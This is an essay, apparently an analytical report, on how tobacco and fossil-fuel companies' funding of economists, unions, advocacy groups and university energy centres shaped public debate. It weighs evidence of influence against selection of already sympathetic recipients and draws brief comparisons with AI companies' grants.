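Levin, a journalist who obtained some of the memos ten years before the settlement, checked several of the boasts in them. Staff wrote in 1987 that they had influenced the choice of a new director for Citizens for Tax Justice, a group that received tobacco money, but there had been only one candidate. They also claimed to have arranged for a Hispanic caucus in Congress to adopt a paper on excise taxes (taxes on particular goods such as cigarettes), but people who had worked for the caucus told Levin that it had never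 adopted one.

A researcher who searches 40 million pages for evidence of scheming will also find more of it than one who reads a random sample. This is a serious problem for claims about the typical donation, but a minor one for claims about a single programme.

### The economists who wrote against cigarette taxes

Congress doubled the federal cigarette tax to 16 cents a pack in 1983. The next year, the Tobacco Institute planned a campaign against further increases. A common argument for cigarette taxes is that smokers impose costs on other people, such as medical bills, and should pay for them. According to *The social cost consultants* (2020), a blog article based on the archive, the Institute wanted economists with academic credibility to tell legislators that this argument was flawed.

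Robert Tollison and James Savarese ran the network. Tollison, an economics professor who had consulted for the industry since at least 1979, knew the academics. Savarese, a consultant, usually dealt with the Institute and invoiced it. They recruited largely through personal contacts in public choice, a field that uses economics to study politics and assumes that officials pursue their own interests. In 1984 Tollison co-edited a book on the subject, and at least nine of its 22 authors worked for the Institute at some point. The organisers claimed to have recruited 42 professors by the end of 1985, although some didn't stay long, according to SourceWatch's *Cash for Comments Economists Network*.

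Public choice economists tend to distrust new taxes, so the Institute probably didn't have to change many minds. Its money paid for articles and testimony that the economists might not otherwise have produced. Yoram Barzel, an economist on one of its early lists, turned the Institute down, but it kept quoting his papers extensively, as SourceWatch notes.

The economics professors usually wrote opinion articles for their local newspapers. The organisers set the topic and a length of 1,200 to 1,400 words. In 1985, at least, the public relations firm Ogilvy & Mather corrected the drafts, and the Institute's lawyers had to clear them before the economists could submit them. The Institute let through some passages it disliked. The economists sent in copies of the published articles to get paid. SourceWatch's *Burton A Abrams* puts the fee at roughly $700 to $3,000, and the organisers added a bonus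 for contacting local legislators.

About 30 articles of this kind attacked a tax plan by Senator Bob Packwood in 1985 and 1986, according to SourceWatch. At $3,000 each, they would have cost $90,000. The Institute later estimated that doubling the federal tax again would cost the industry $1.5 billion in sales. If a fifth of that was profit, the articles would have paid for themselves by making such an increase 0.03 percentage points less likely.

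Most of the economists did not disclose the payments, although letters in the archive show they knew who the client was. Newspaper readers therefore saw them as local professors with no apparent stake.

The economists may have believed everything they wrote, but they could have argued against many other taxes, and the organisers chose the one that mattered to cigarette companies. The Institute paid by the article and approved each one, so an economist who came to think that cigarette taxes were justified would have lost the income. Editors could have taken the arrangement into account if they had known about it.

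The blog and SourceWatch, a campaigning wiki, are openly hostile to the economists, and SourceWatch calls the fees bribes. They trace the sums and procedures they describe to documents, so those details are more trustworthy than their judgements. Some industry work was more plainly deceptive. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, found that the company had secretly written two reports that named a marketing professor, J. J. Boddewyn, as their editor. The Tobacco Institute then helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress.

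The network shrank along with the Institute's budget. In the late 1980s the industry paid $15,500 for the economists to appear at a single convention. By about 1992 the Institute had cut its tax witnesses from one economist in every state to three in total, according to the same blog's *Overview of previous posts here*.

### How an argument about fairness became useful

A cigarette tax takes a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's. A tax rise of 16 cents a pack costs a pack-a-day smoker $58 more a year, which is 0.6% of a $10,000 income but 0.06% of a $100,000 income. *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking* (Evans, Ringel and Stech, 1999) found that smokers pay the whole tax through higher prices, and that cigarette taxes became more regressive as richer people gave up smoking.

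Their estimates also imply that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by 3–5% at first and 5–9% in the long run, so a higher tax would save some poor smokers' lives. A union that weighed both effects could reasonably have opposed the tax, or supported it on condition that Congress spent the revenue on health care for low-paid workers.

The Tobacco Institute was poorly placed to argue that cigarette taxes were unfair, so in 1984 it planned to find labour, minority and liberal groups "to argue against excise taxes for us". *Building Alliances in Unlikely Places* (Campbell and Balbach, 2009) describes how the industry presented cigarette taxes as a question of tax fairness to attract such groups, and created a labour-management committee to put some distance between the groups and the companies.

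Five unions sat on the committee. One of them had 17,000 tobacco workers among its 135,000 members, Levin reported, but across the other four, fewer than one member in 200 worked in the industry. In June 1986 the Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee (1986) recorded success in getting excise-tax provisions out of Packwood's bill. The industry also paid groups outside the committee that had aims of their own:

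| Recipient | Tobacco money | The recipient's aim | What the industry wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Tax Justice | About $3,000 a month in the late 1980s | Higher taxes on business and the wealthy | Opposition to excise taxes |
| Coalition of Labor Union Women | At least $221,500 between 1988 and 1996 | A stronger role for women in unions | Opposition to excise taxes and workplace smoking rules |
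| National Energy Management Institute | More than $6 million in the 1980s and 1990s | Work for sheet-metal firms and workers | Better ventilation instead of smoking bans |

The monthly payments made up nearly 15% of Citizens for Tax Justice's budget. David Wilhelm, its former director, told Levin that the group would be "crazy" to turn away tobacco companies that wanted to join it in talking about unfair taxes.

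Although it represented large corporations, the Tobacco Institute also helped the group publicise its yearly list of corporations that paid little or no tax. The Institute's staff understood that liberal groups wanted revenue for social programmes, and would find it easier to oppose cigarette taxes if they could point to another source of money. *The Policy Dystopia Model* calls alliances in which tobacco companies adopt a cause with no business connection to cigarettes "grafted common interests", and its review of the industry's political activity identified more than 50 of them.

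The industry's support grew. The Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee (1994) set out a national strategy to defeat a cigarette tax proposal, at a time when President Clinton hoped to use such a tax to help pay for universal health care. SourceWatch's *Citizens for Tax Justice* quotes a sum of $108,000 for that group from an undated document with the same title as the strategy.

The industry hid its role most in the Consumer Tax Alliance, which the Tobacco Institute formed in 1989 and Wilhelm directed. *The alcohol industry, the tobacco industry, and excise taxes in the US* finds that tobacco companies were the Alliance's main contributors but that the Alliance rarely disclosed this. It presented itself as a coalition of unions and public-interest groups, yet only an Institute official and the labour committee's lawyer could sign its cheques. Between late June and September 1990 it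 received about $2.7 million from the Institute, more than three quarters of its income in that period, and ran television advertisements in 15 states. When a radio interviewer asked Wilhelm who funded the Alliance, he named unions and a farmers' group.

The Institute's pollster found that opposition to using excise taxes to reduce the federal deficit rose from 50% to 64% after the advertisements, though the national budget debate may have caused some of that change. In October, Congress agreed to raise the cigarette tax by 8 cents, half of what the industry had feared. Nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the Alliance.

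The industry's money influenced which of the unions' beliefs the public heard about. The Alliance's member unions sincerely thought cigarette taxes were unfair to workers, but the budget talks also covered income taxes and social spending. A tax-fairness group with $3 million of its own might well have spent it on advertisements for a higher top rate of income tax.

### Union women and ventilation workers

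*Union Women, the Tobacco Industry, and Excise Taxes* (Balbach and Campbell, 2009) traces how the industry used the issue of excise taxes to build a partnership with the Coalition of Labor Union Women between 1987 and 1997. The coalition had about 15,000 members in 1985 and needed help with recruitment brochures and conferences. The Tobacco Institute's advisers recommended covering such expenses, even when they had nothing to do with tobacco, to strengthen the alliance.

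In May 1990 the coalition released a study of how federal taxes affected working women and sent it to every member of Congress. Ogilvy & Mather had helped design, draft and produce the study. The Institute also drafted newspaper articles for the coalition's president, Joyce Miller, to submit. It had set aside $50,000 for a coalition handbook on workplace hazards, which said that restricting smoking would not solve the problem of bad air in offices.

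The coalition might have taken these positions without the money. It rarely departed from the policies of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, which had opposed smoke-free workplace rules since at least 1980. Unions also reasonably worried that employers would ban cigarettes and leave more dangerous fumes alone. But the coalition's members breathed other people's smoke at work, and evidence was growing that this was harmful. That was a good reason to reconsider, but the coalition risked losing about $25,000 a year if it did.

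The National Energy Management Institute, a joint body of sheet-metal contractors and workers, was closer to the training bodies that AI companies now fund. It used tobacco money to train workers to detect indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke and recommend better ventilation, which sheet-metal workers would install. The training was probably useful, since many buildings have bad ventilation. But the tobacco industry promoted the institute as an authority on indoor air while campaigning against smoking bans, and did not publicly disclose that it funded the institute.

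The industry's influence over unions weakened when members could see that smoke was hurting them. Flight attendants' unions supported a ban on smoking in aircraft, so the AFL-CIO stayed neutral and Congress passed it. *Labor and the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee in New York State* (Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues, 2005) reports that most unions in New York, where the committee had sought labour support since the mid-1980s, had changed their position by the late 1990s.

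### African American leadership groups

Valerie Yerger and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), studied about 700 internal tobacco industry documents on its relations with African American leaders. They found that the industry had given money to more than 60 African American organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the National Urban League, according to UCSF's *Secret documents reveal tobacco industry influence African American groups* (2002).

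Some of the tobacco companies' support for community groups predated the campaign against cigarette taxes. In the 1950s, white supremacists called for a boycott of Philip Morris because it hired black salesmen and its president sat on the Urban League's board. By 1987, Levin found, cigarette companies were giving the Urban League more than $400,000 a year, and black, Hispanic and women's groups together at least $4.5 million.

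The companies gave more self-interested reasons for this support internally than in public. In 1983 Brown & Williamson promised the NAACP that it would buy more from minority-owned firms, with a first-year target of $26 million. A year later, the company wrote in a marketing document that sales and profits were the "sole reason" for its interest in black and Hispanic communities. In 1990 a Philip Morris employee wrote that the company sponsored internships to build early relationships with people likely to enter public policy.

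In 1987 two members of the Congressional Black Caucus asked Philip Morris for $75,000 to sponsor their foundation's fashion shows. Marketing executives refused because the audience weren't the customers they wanted. Stanley Scott, a vice president for public affairs, sent a memo asking them to reconsider, explaining that the company's Washington office had just requested contact with four caucus members about cigarette taxes. The company then paid. Scott's memo is very direct evidence of a political motive, because marketing had already rejected the sponsorship on commercial grounds.

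It is harder to tell whether such payments changed the caucus's position. Its alternative federal budget in 1981 included a 10% rise in the tobacco tax, but by 1984 the caucus opposed any increase, and Yerger and Malone could not establish why. In 1987 a caucus task force reported that excise taxes were unfair to the poor and to minorities. The Tobacco Institute coordinated the press conference and arranged for 20 black publications to print articles by the caucus's chair, Mervyn Dymally. The institute's president took credit for convincing the caucus, but Levin's checks show why such claims need independent confirmation.

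Industry-funded economics also reached civil-rights leaders indirectly. In 1985 the Reverend Jesse Jackson cited a study that found the tobacco tax burden could be ten times as great for black consumers. The economist who wrote it had been affiliated with the tobacco industry since at least 1973, though Jackson may not have known this.

Recipients sometimes resisted. The caucus's foundation refused to let Philip Morris put a cigarette brand's name on the fashion show. But when Mark Mitchell, a doctor on the foundation's internship programme, objected in 1984 to free cigarettes at its events, its director forwarded the complaint to the RJ Reynolds representative who supplied them and asked for the industry's view. Tobacco companies kept a presence at the foundation's events.

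In January 1990 RJ Reynolds planned to test Uptown, a menthol cigarette aimed at African Americans, in Philadelphia. Community leaders and the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, protested, and the company cancelled the test within days. Benjamin Hooks, who led the NAACP, asked the company for a meeting but did not publicly oppose the cigarette. In a memo written before the planned launch, RJ Reynolds had listed Hooks as someone it could ask for help if protests spread. Hooks had already argued in public that it was paternalistic to think black people couldn't resist an advertisement, so his restraint may have reflected his own views.

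Silence from other groups is just as hard to interpret. Tobacco Institute staff wrote in 1986 that most of the women's organisations they had approached had assured them that smoking was not a priority "for the time being". A small organisation can't campaign on everything, so this could have been true whoever funded it. But groups had some reason to fear losing the industry's money. The Council of State Governments received at least $75,000 a year from the industry, and in 1986 it hosted a conference on indoor pollution that tobacco lobbyists considered biased against them. Levin reported that the companies then withheld their usual donations to one of the council's regional meetings.

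*Public enemy no. 1* reports that members of many AIDS and gay-rights groups demanded that their boards refuse tobacco funding in the 1990s, as evidence grew that smoking was especially harmful to people with AIDS.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Derek Yach, who had once led the World Health Organization's work against tobacco, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (*Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire* examines how the press covered it). Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged it $80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*. The Foundation's stated goal was to end smoking. It also promoted research on less harmful alternatives, such as the heated tobacco devices that the company had begun to sell.

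The Foundation's bylaws and its agreement with the company declared it independent and gave it control of its own research. Such clauses can protect a study's conclusions, but the company was still the Foundation's only source of income. The Foundation's mission also suited the company, which gains if smokers switch to its devices instead of giving up nicotine.

WHO refused to work with the Foundation in 2017. In early 2019 the Foundation wrote to WHO's executive board proposing a collaboration, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, refused again and urged governments to do the same, *Public health round-up* reported. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health had also ruled out working with the Foundation. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes these refusals to the source of the Foundation's money, not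 to its particular arguments.

Refusing also had drawbacks. Smokers who can't quit might benefit from a less harmful product, and good research on that question is expensive. If most independent researchers stay away from a funder, those who remain are more likely to be sympathetic to it, so a boycott can make the funded research less balanced. But accepting would have lent the company the reputation of the world's leading health body while WHO was asking governments to keep tobacco companies out of health policy.

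Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, followed the Foundation from 2017 to 2021 and found marked similarities to earlier corporate attempts to influence science, including research friendly to the industry. They started with a list of known corporate tactics and looked for matches, which is a good way to find resemblances but can't show how much of the Foundation's research was sound.

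Passing money through the Foundation also made its origin easier to miss. A doctor who wrote about smoking during the pandemic declared that neither they nor the research centre they helped direct had received tobacco funding. The journal later published a *Correction* (2021) because the centre had received grants from the Foundation.

Philip Morris International cut its yearly payments in 2020. In 2023 it ended the pledge with a final payment of $122.5 million, and the Foundation said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry. The Foundation has since renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. After the final payment, the company had no future payments to withhold, although the organisation was still spending the company's money.

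## Fossil-fuel companies' funding of economists, universities and advocacy groups

Oil and gas companies have long paid for economic studies, university research centres and civil-society groups, much as AI companies do now. Researchers have compared what funded and unfunded organisations wrote. One large environmental group took money from the gas industry for three years and then refused it, so researchers can also compare its positions before and after.

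### Economists hired to estimate costs

In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, paid the consulting firm Charles River Associates to estimate the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20%. David Montgomery, an economist who had worked for the federal government, concluded that the cut would require a tax of $200 a ton and shrink the economy by 1.7% by 2020. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the work of Montgomery and his colleagues from that report until 2017.

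In their 1997 study of the planned Kyoto climate treaty, for example, the economists forecast how much carbon rich countries would emit without a treaty and subtracted what a treaty would allow. They assumed that most of the difference would have to come from using less energy, calculated how far prices would have to rise to achieve that, and estimated the resulting loss of output and jobs. Because they modelled the economy as already running as well as it could, any limit on emissions was bound to shrink it.

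The model did not put a value on avoided warming or cleaner air. In 1998 Montgomery and a colleague, Paul Bernstein, estimated that the Kyoto treaty would cost $100 billion a year. If they were right and the treaty would also have prevented $130 billion of damage a year, the country would have gained $30 billion a year by joining. If the treaty would have prevented only $40 billion a year, the country would have lost $60 billion a year. A study that counts only costs would give a loss of $100 billion in both cases, so it can't show whether the treaty was worth joining.

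The estimated costs depended heavily on the assumed price of carbon-free energy. The 1997 model assumed that a carbon-free source would take over once carbon became expensive enough, but that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. Replacing $10 billion of fossil energy would then cost an extra $50 billion or $30 billion, respectively. If clean energy cost only 1.5 times as much as fossil fuel, the extra cost would be $5 billion.

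Bernstein told Franta in 2017 that API probably knew the models would show a cost. He still thought the analyses were sound cost estimates and useful for comparing ways to reach the same climate target. He objected to people using them as a reason to do nothing, and said, "I would rather have a chance to tell the whole story."

The high estimates were not simply made to order, though. In 1991 the Department of Energy put the tax needed for the same 20% cut at $500 a ton, more than double Montgomery's figure. Bernstein also pointed out that a climate programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did similar work. Neither comparison is fully independent, because the Bush administration opposed emission cuts and fossil-fuel companies helped fund the MIT programme. The Clinton administration, which wanted a treaty, put Kyoto's cost at a tenth of Montgomery and Bernstein's figure.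 (Franta has a possible conflict of interest too, and discloses it: he has been a consulting expert in climate lawsuits.)

An economist studying a tax on AI use could leave out the benefits in the same way. They might correctly estimate how much the tax would slow adoption but not mention the wage insurance that the revenue could pay for.

### What politicians did with the figures

Opponents of climate policy cited these economists for more than 20 years:

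| Year | Policy | Estimated loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | President Clinton's energy tax | $73 billion of output and nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998 | Died in the Senate |
| 1998 | Kyoto treaty | $100 billion a year | Senate did not ratify it |
| 2003 | Carbon trading bill | Up to 610,000 jobs by 2020 | Senate rejected it, 55–43 |
| 2009 | Carbon trading bill | 2.3–2.7 million jobs a year until 2030 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
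| 2017 | Paris climate agreement | 6.5 million jobs by 2040 | President Trump announced withdrawal |

The economists produced the 1993 and 2017 estimates while working at other consulting firms. API paid for the first two studies in the table, and a business-backed group that opposed regulation paid for the last one.

The 1991 report disclosed API's funding, unlike most articles by the tobacco industry's economists, but people who quoted its figures often left this out. An API executive cited Charles River Associates in a letter to the New York Times without mentioning who had paid for the work. Mobil, an API member, did the same in newspaper advertisements in 1997. In 2009 a congresswoman called Charles River Associates "independent". Disclosing the funder on a study's cover therefore does little to inform people who only hear its headline figure in a speech.

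By 2013 critics had challenged Charles River Associates' work, including in a 2005 report for an environmental group, but their objections were less well known than the firm's numbers. That year Senator James Inhofe called the firm "a credible group that to my knowledge no one has challenged."

Franta concludes that the consultants played a key role in defeating climate policy. Politicians used the consultants' figures in speeches, but this does not show that the figures changed votes. Inhofe would almost certainly have opposed the bills anyway. Seven senators would have had to switch sides to pass the 2003 bill, and it is hard to say whether a fuller estimate would have persuaded that many. The figures may have had more effect on voters, who heard them in multimillion-dollar advertising campaigns.

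### The tone of university energy centres

Fossil-fuel companies also fund university centres that publish policy reports, most of which aren't peer-reviewed. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, examined 1,168,194 sentences from 26 such centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used public lists of donors to sort the centres by how much each seemed to depend on fossil-fuel money. They then used VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative based on its words, to score the sentences that mentioned each energy source.

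Centres with large fossil-fuel donors wrote more positively about natural gas than about wind or hydropower, and were about as positive about gas as the gas industry's associations. Centres that depended less on such money were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas. The centres with large fossil-fuel donors also wrote more warmly in sentences that named their funders.

Bordoff and Heal (2025) disputed these results in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*. Jason Bordoff works at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study described as fossil-funded, and Almond is a professor at the same university. Their main objection is that VADER rates the tone of a whole sentence rather than the view of gas it expresses. For example, it gave a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About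 a third of the Columbia centre's 1,556 "sentences" about gas were fragments such as page headers and pieces of tables.

Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in the same 1,556 extracts:

| Rating | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This is good evidence that VADER exaggerated how favourable the Columbia centre was. But positive extracts still outnumbered negative ones by about two to one in ChatGPT's ratings, and this test covered only one centre. If VADER made the same errors on every centre's reports, it would have obscured the differences between centres rather than created them. Rating the reports of all 26 centres with a better tool would show whether the gap remains.

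The objection to the comparison group is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes a lot about geopolitics, where gas appears next to words such as "security" and "abundance". Some of the comparison centres focus on sustainability, where gas appears mainly as a pollutant. The centres' tone could differ for that reason even if funding had no effect.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, add that two of the study's own results don't fit its conclusion. The less fossil-funded centres were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded ones, and more positive about gas than about wind. The oil result is hard to square with the study's conclusion because most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas. It may matter less, though, because the companies' case in climate debates rested on gas as a cleaner replacement for coal, and nobody made that case for oil.

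### Telling influence from selection

Even a perfect measure of tone could not show that money changed what the centres wrote, because companies may give to centres that already agree with them. According to Bordoff and Heal, the study's researchers acknowledge that they have no causal evidence.

Suppose there are 20 centres. Ten favour gas and write positively about it 60% of the time, while the other ten are sceptical and do so 30% of the time. A gas company funds eight of the favourable centres and two of the sceptical ones. The funded centres write positively about gas 54% of the time on average and the unfunded ones 36%, a gap of 18 points, even though the funding did not change what any centre wrote.

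Researchers could get better evidence by following the same centre before and after it receives money. This wouldn't be conclusive either, since a company might pick a centre whose views were already moving towards its own. The most useful cases would be those where funding stopped for a reason unrelated to the research, such as a fall in oil prices that led the company to cut all its grants. If the centre's tone then changed more than that of similar centres, the company's choice of whom to fund could not explain the change.

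The right remedy also depends on this difference. A contract that guarantees researchers' freedom to publish should help if money changes what they write, but it would do very little if companies select researchers who already agree with them, because those researchers would publish the same things anyway. Selection can still distort public debate by helping only sympathetic research centres to grow, but the remedy for that is for other funders to support sceptical centres.

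For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) collected 40,785 texts, totalling more than 39 million words, that 164 organisations opposed to action on climate change wrote between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced texts meant to polarise the issue. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that certain themes also became more common in these organisations' texts over time, including the claim that the climate changes in natural cycles.

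All 164 organisations were already on the same side, so they were probably more alike than a geopolitics centre and a sustainability centre are. Farrell's evidence is also better than a single snapshot because the texts span 20 years. But companies could still have chosen to fund the groups that were most willing to polarise. Farrell writes that corporate funding influences the content of the texts, a stronger claim than his data can support. A later study of conservative think tanks, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, describes the earlier findings as correlations. It tried to link funding to specific claims, but gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations, far too few to settle the question.

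### What universities have learned and changed since 2024

There is still little research on fossil-fuel companies' funding of universities. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a 2024 review of thousands of articles on industry funding of research, only a handful of which were about oil and gas companies.

A 2026 study led by Noel Healy of Salem State University reports that six fossil-fuel companies gave American universities more than $700 million between 2010 and 2020. Mother Jones' *How corporate influencers facilitated Trump’s assault on climate research* (2026) reports that some agreements gave outsiders control over hiring and curricula. Such control is stronger evidence of influence than a difference in tone, because a company that only wanted to support like-minded professors wouldn't need it.

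Journalists have also obtained correspondence between a funder and its researchers. *Carbon Captured*, an investigation by ProPublica and the news site Drilled, found that oil companies had paid researchers' salaries, kept offices on campuses and sometimes could veto projects. It also examines a famous 2004 paper from a Princeton research centre that BP sponsored. The paper divided the task of cutting emissions into "wedges", each a separate way to avoid billions of tons of carbon dioxide. One wedge was capturing carbon and storing it underground, which would let companies keep selling fossil fuels.

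Revkin's *A New Look at a Famous Climate-Solutions Paper Raises Fresh Questions* summarizes reporters' findings that the researchers behind the paper coordinated with BP executives and showed them several drafts. The reporters also found that the researchers had stretched the facts by presenting carbon capture as proven at industrial scale. Revkin, a veteran climate journalist, thought the coordination was the most significant finding, but noted that the paper's other "wedges", or proposed climate solutions, could also be called oversold. If so, the researchers may have been too optimistic in general, not just about BP's preferred technology. The companies say they support innovation and needed science, and the universities say their safeguards preserve academic independence.

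Fossil-fuel money can also harm researchers who never took it. Jacquelyn Gill, an ecologist at the University of Maine, wrote that she now has to wonder how much BP's money influenced a colleague's work on forests. Even if it had no influence, she expects to ask whenever she decides whether to cite a paper.

These findings have led to more disclosure but few bans. Stanford University (2024) reported that its committee was concerned about an "inhibiting effect" on academic freedom, and Stanford does not restrict fossil-fuel funding. Princeton restricted funding from certain companies but later reversed some of the restrictions, according to Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026). Yoder (2026) reported in *How elite universities got tangled up in politics and petroleum* that BP let its contract with Princeton expire in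 2025.

A Columbia University committee also advised against a ban (Columbia University, 2026). It found that fossil-fuel companies provided only 0.1% of the university's sponsored research funding and about 3% of gifts for research and other academic work. But the money was concentrated in the Center on Global Energy Policy, which received far more of it than the rest of Columbia combined. It made up about 15% of the centre's funding in 2025. At MIT's Energy Initiative, oil and gas companies have provided about 45% of the more than $1 billion raised since 2006, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. An industry can therefore fund a large share of a university's research on that industry even when it funds very little of the university's research overall.

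Columbia's committee considered general-purpose gifts riskier than grants for particular projects. Columbia checks each sponsored project for conflicts of interest, and the resulting papers normally name the funder. A general gift lets the recipient choose its topics, but the money goes into a common pool, so no particular paper has to mention it. Almond, Du and Papp found that only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres published between 2009 and 2020 included a funding acknowledgement. The OpenAI Foundation's unrestricted grants to community groups also let recipients choose what to work on, but no particular publication has to mention them.

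The committee wants the energy centre to state on its home page that it takes fossil-fuel money and to link its papers to a full list of donors. It also wants the university to label such funding in its databases, because staff had to compile the figures by hand. The committee's chairs said it had found no conclusive evidence of undue influence. That is only mildly reassuring, because the committee reviewed existing research and policies but did not test the centre's reports itself, and it took no position on the dispute over the Almond study.

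Universities may soon find fossil-fuel money harder to refuse, because the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of federal research funding in 2025. Healy says that scientists have been deleting "climate change" from grant applications to avoid rejection. Critics fear the same self-censorship from corporate grants, so replacing those grants with government funding would not always remove it.

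### The Sierra Club's gas money

The Sierra Club is the largest environmental group in the United States. Between 2007 and 2010 it received more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected to Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's biggest gas producers. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The Club used the money for Beyond Coal, its campaign to close coal-fired power stations and stop new ones. Chesapeake also had a reason to want the campaign to succeed, since utilities that gave up coal would probably buy more gas.

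The Club's leaders already saw some merit in gas. Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, by Michael Brune, then its executive director, says the board had decided around the time the first donations arrived that gas might be needed on the way to clean energy. Many other large environmental groups accepted gas as a "bridge fuel" that could replace coal until wind and solar grew, according to TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*. Selection, in which funders choose groups that already lean their way, therefore explains much of this case.

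The Club's response when local members objected looks more like influence. In October 2009 its New York chapter called for a ban on fracking, which involves pumping water and chemicals into rock to release gas. Burger (2012), one of the chapter's leaders, recalls in *Fracking* that national staff said the resolution was inconsistent with Club policy and told members not to speak about it publicly. A delegation then went to San Francisco and found that most of the national board knew very little about fracking. The chapter's members did not know about the donations, but suspected something was wrong.

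Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone at Chesapeake asked for the chapter's silence, and a national organisation might ask a chapter to follow its policy even without a donor to please. Still, Chesapeake's millions of dollars gave the Club's staff a reason not to look closely at fracking. The money probably made them slower to listen, though by months rather than years.

The Club changed its position on gas despite the donations. Brune became executive director in March 2010 and met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days. The Club soon dropped the phrase "bridge fuel" from its energy policy. In August the board agreed to end all funding from fossil-fuel companies and their executives, because the Club's policies and the gas industry's practices were increasingly in conflict. The Club turned down a further $30 million in promised donations, according to *How Sierra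 Club Took Millions From Gas Industry* (Walsh, 2012).

Several things made the reversal possible. The New York chapter could pass its own resolution and send people to lobby the board, and its members lived near the proposed wells, so they learned about fracking from their neighbours rather than from the national office. Brune was new and had no history with the donor, whereas his predecessor, Carl Pope, had praised gas at events alongside Chesapeake's chief executive. The Club could also survive without the money, since $26 million over three years was about $6 a year for each of the 1.4 million members it had in 2012.

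Many of the small nonprofits that AI companies fund have none of these advantages, partly because they have no chapters that could challenge their directors.

The donations stayed secret until February 2012, so public pressure doesn't explain the Sierra Club's decision to refuse the money. In the week they became public, a reporter and two West Virginia activists asked whether the Club took money from Chesapeake. Brune told the activists that it accepted nothing from gas companies and would not in future. This was true, but it left out the $26 million the Club had already taken. The Club confirmed the donations only as TIME published the story, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012). A disclosure rule that covered only current donors would have allowed Brune's answer.

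Publicity may have had more to do with the Club's announcement of a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas in May 2012, three months after the disclosure. Sheppard (2012) reported in *Natural Gas Puts Greens in Tough Spot* that the new campaign had five staff, while the Club's coal campaign had 150. The coal campaign was ten years old and had received $50 million from Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire who supported gas drilling under strict regulation. Although the Club was free to oppose gas, its donors had left it much better equipped to campaign against coal.

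### The NAACP's warning to its branches

At the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, the roles were reversed. Its local and state branches took the money, and the national office objected.

NAACP branches run largely independently, and energy companies were among their donors. Grist reported that state NAACP officials in Florida, Illinois and California opposed renewable energy efforts, raising questions about their donors' influence. On 1 April 2019 the national organisation published *Fossil Fueled Foolery*, a list of ten tactics it believed the fossil-fuel industry used. According to DeSmog's *NAACP Reveals Tactics Fossil Fuel Industry Uses to Manipulate Communities of Color* (2019), these included financing politicians, and the NAACP report accused companies of trying to use the authority of minority-led groups. The NAACP (2021) later published a second edition.

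The report relies on what members and partners observed, so it can't show how often donations changed a branch's position. Branches could also have had their own reasons. A subsidy for rooftop solar panels, for example, might raise bills for poorer households that can't afford the panels. The argument that cigarette taxes are unfair to the poor was similarly both partly true and useful to a donor. But a branch's members may live near the most polluting power stations, which would give the branch a strong reason to weigh cleaner air against higher bills.

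In both the Sierra Club and the NAACP, the people who objected to the donations did not depend on them. They were local members in the Sierra Club and national leaders in the NAACP, so the two cases do not suggest that either group is consistently harder to influence. The Sierra Club's board could vote to stop accepting the donations, but the NAACP's national office had to persuade its branches. Penn (2020) reported that the national office was sending staff to urge branches to fight pollution even if they lost donations from utilities and fossil-fuel companies. A branch that took this advice might have had to find another donor or cut its programmes.

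## Studies that measure what corporate money does

Most of what is known about tobacco and fossil-fuel donations comes from companies that courts or journalists had reason to investigate, so those donations may be worse than the typical corporate gift. Researchers have also studied many firms at once, in work that covers donations by large American companies, sponsored medical research, and how far readers trust economists who have a conflict of interest.

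### Donations that follow committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a company's foundation gives more to charities in a politician's district when that politician becomes more useful to the company. It covers 324 foundations of large American companies from 1998 to 2014.

They treated a member of the House of Representatives as useful to a company if the member sat on a committee that oversees an issue the company lobbies on. For each company and district, they counted how many of the company's main issues, taken from its lobbying disclosures, the representative's committees covered. The count changes when the representative switches committees or the company switches priorities. They then compared a foundation's giving to the same district at different times, so a bank's habit of donating in New York could not produce the result.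 Almond, Du and Papp compared different university energy centres with each other, so their result could reflect lasting differences between the centres.

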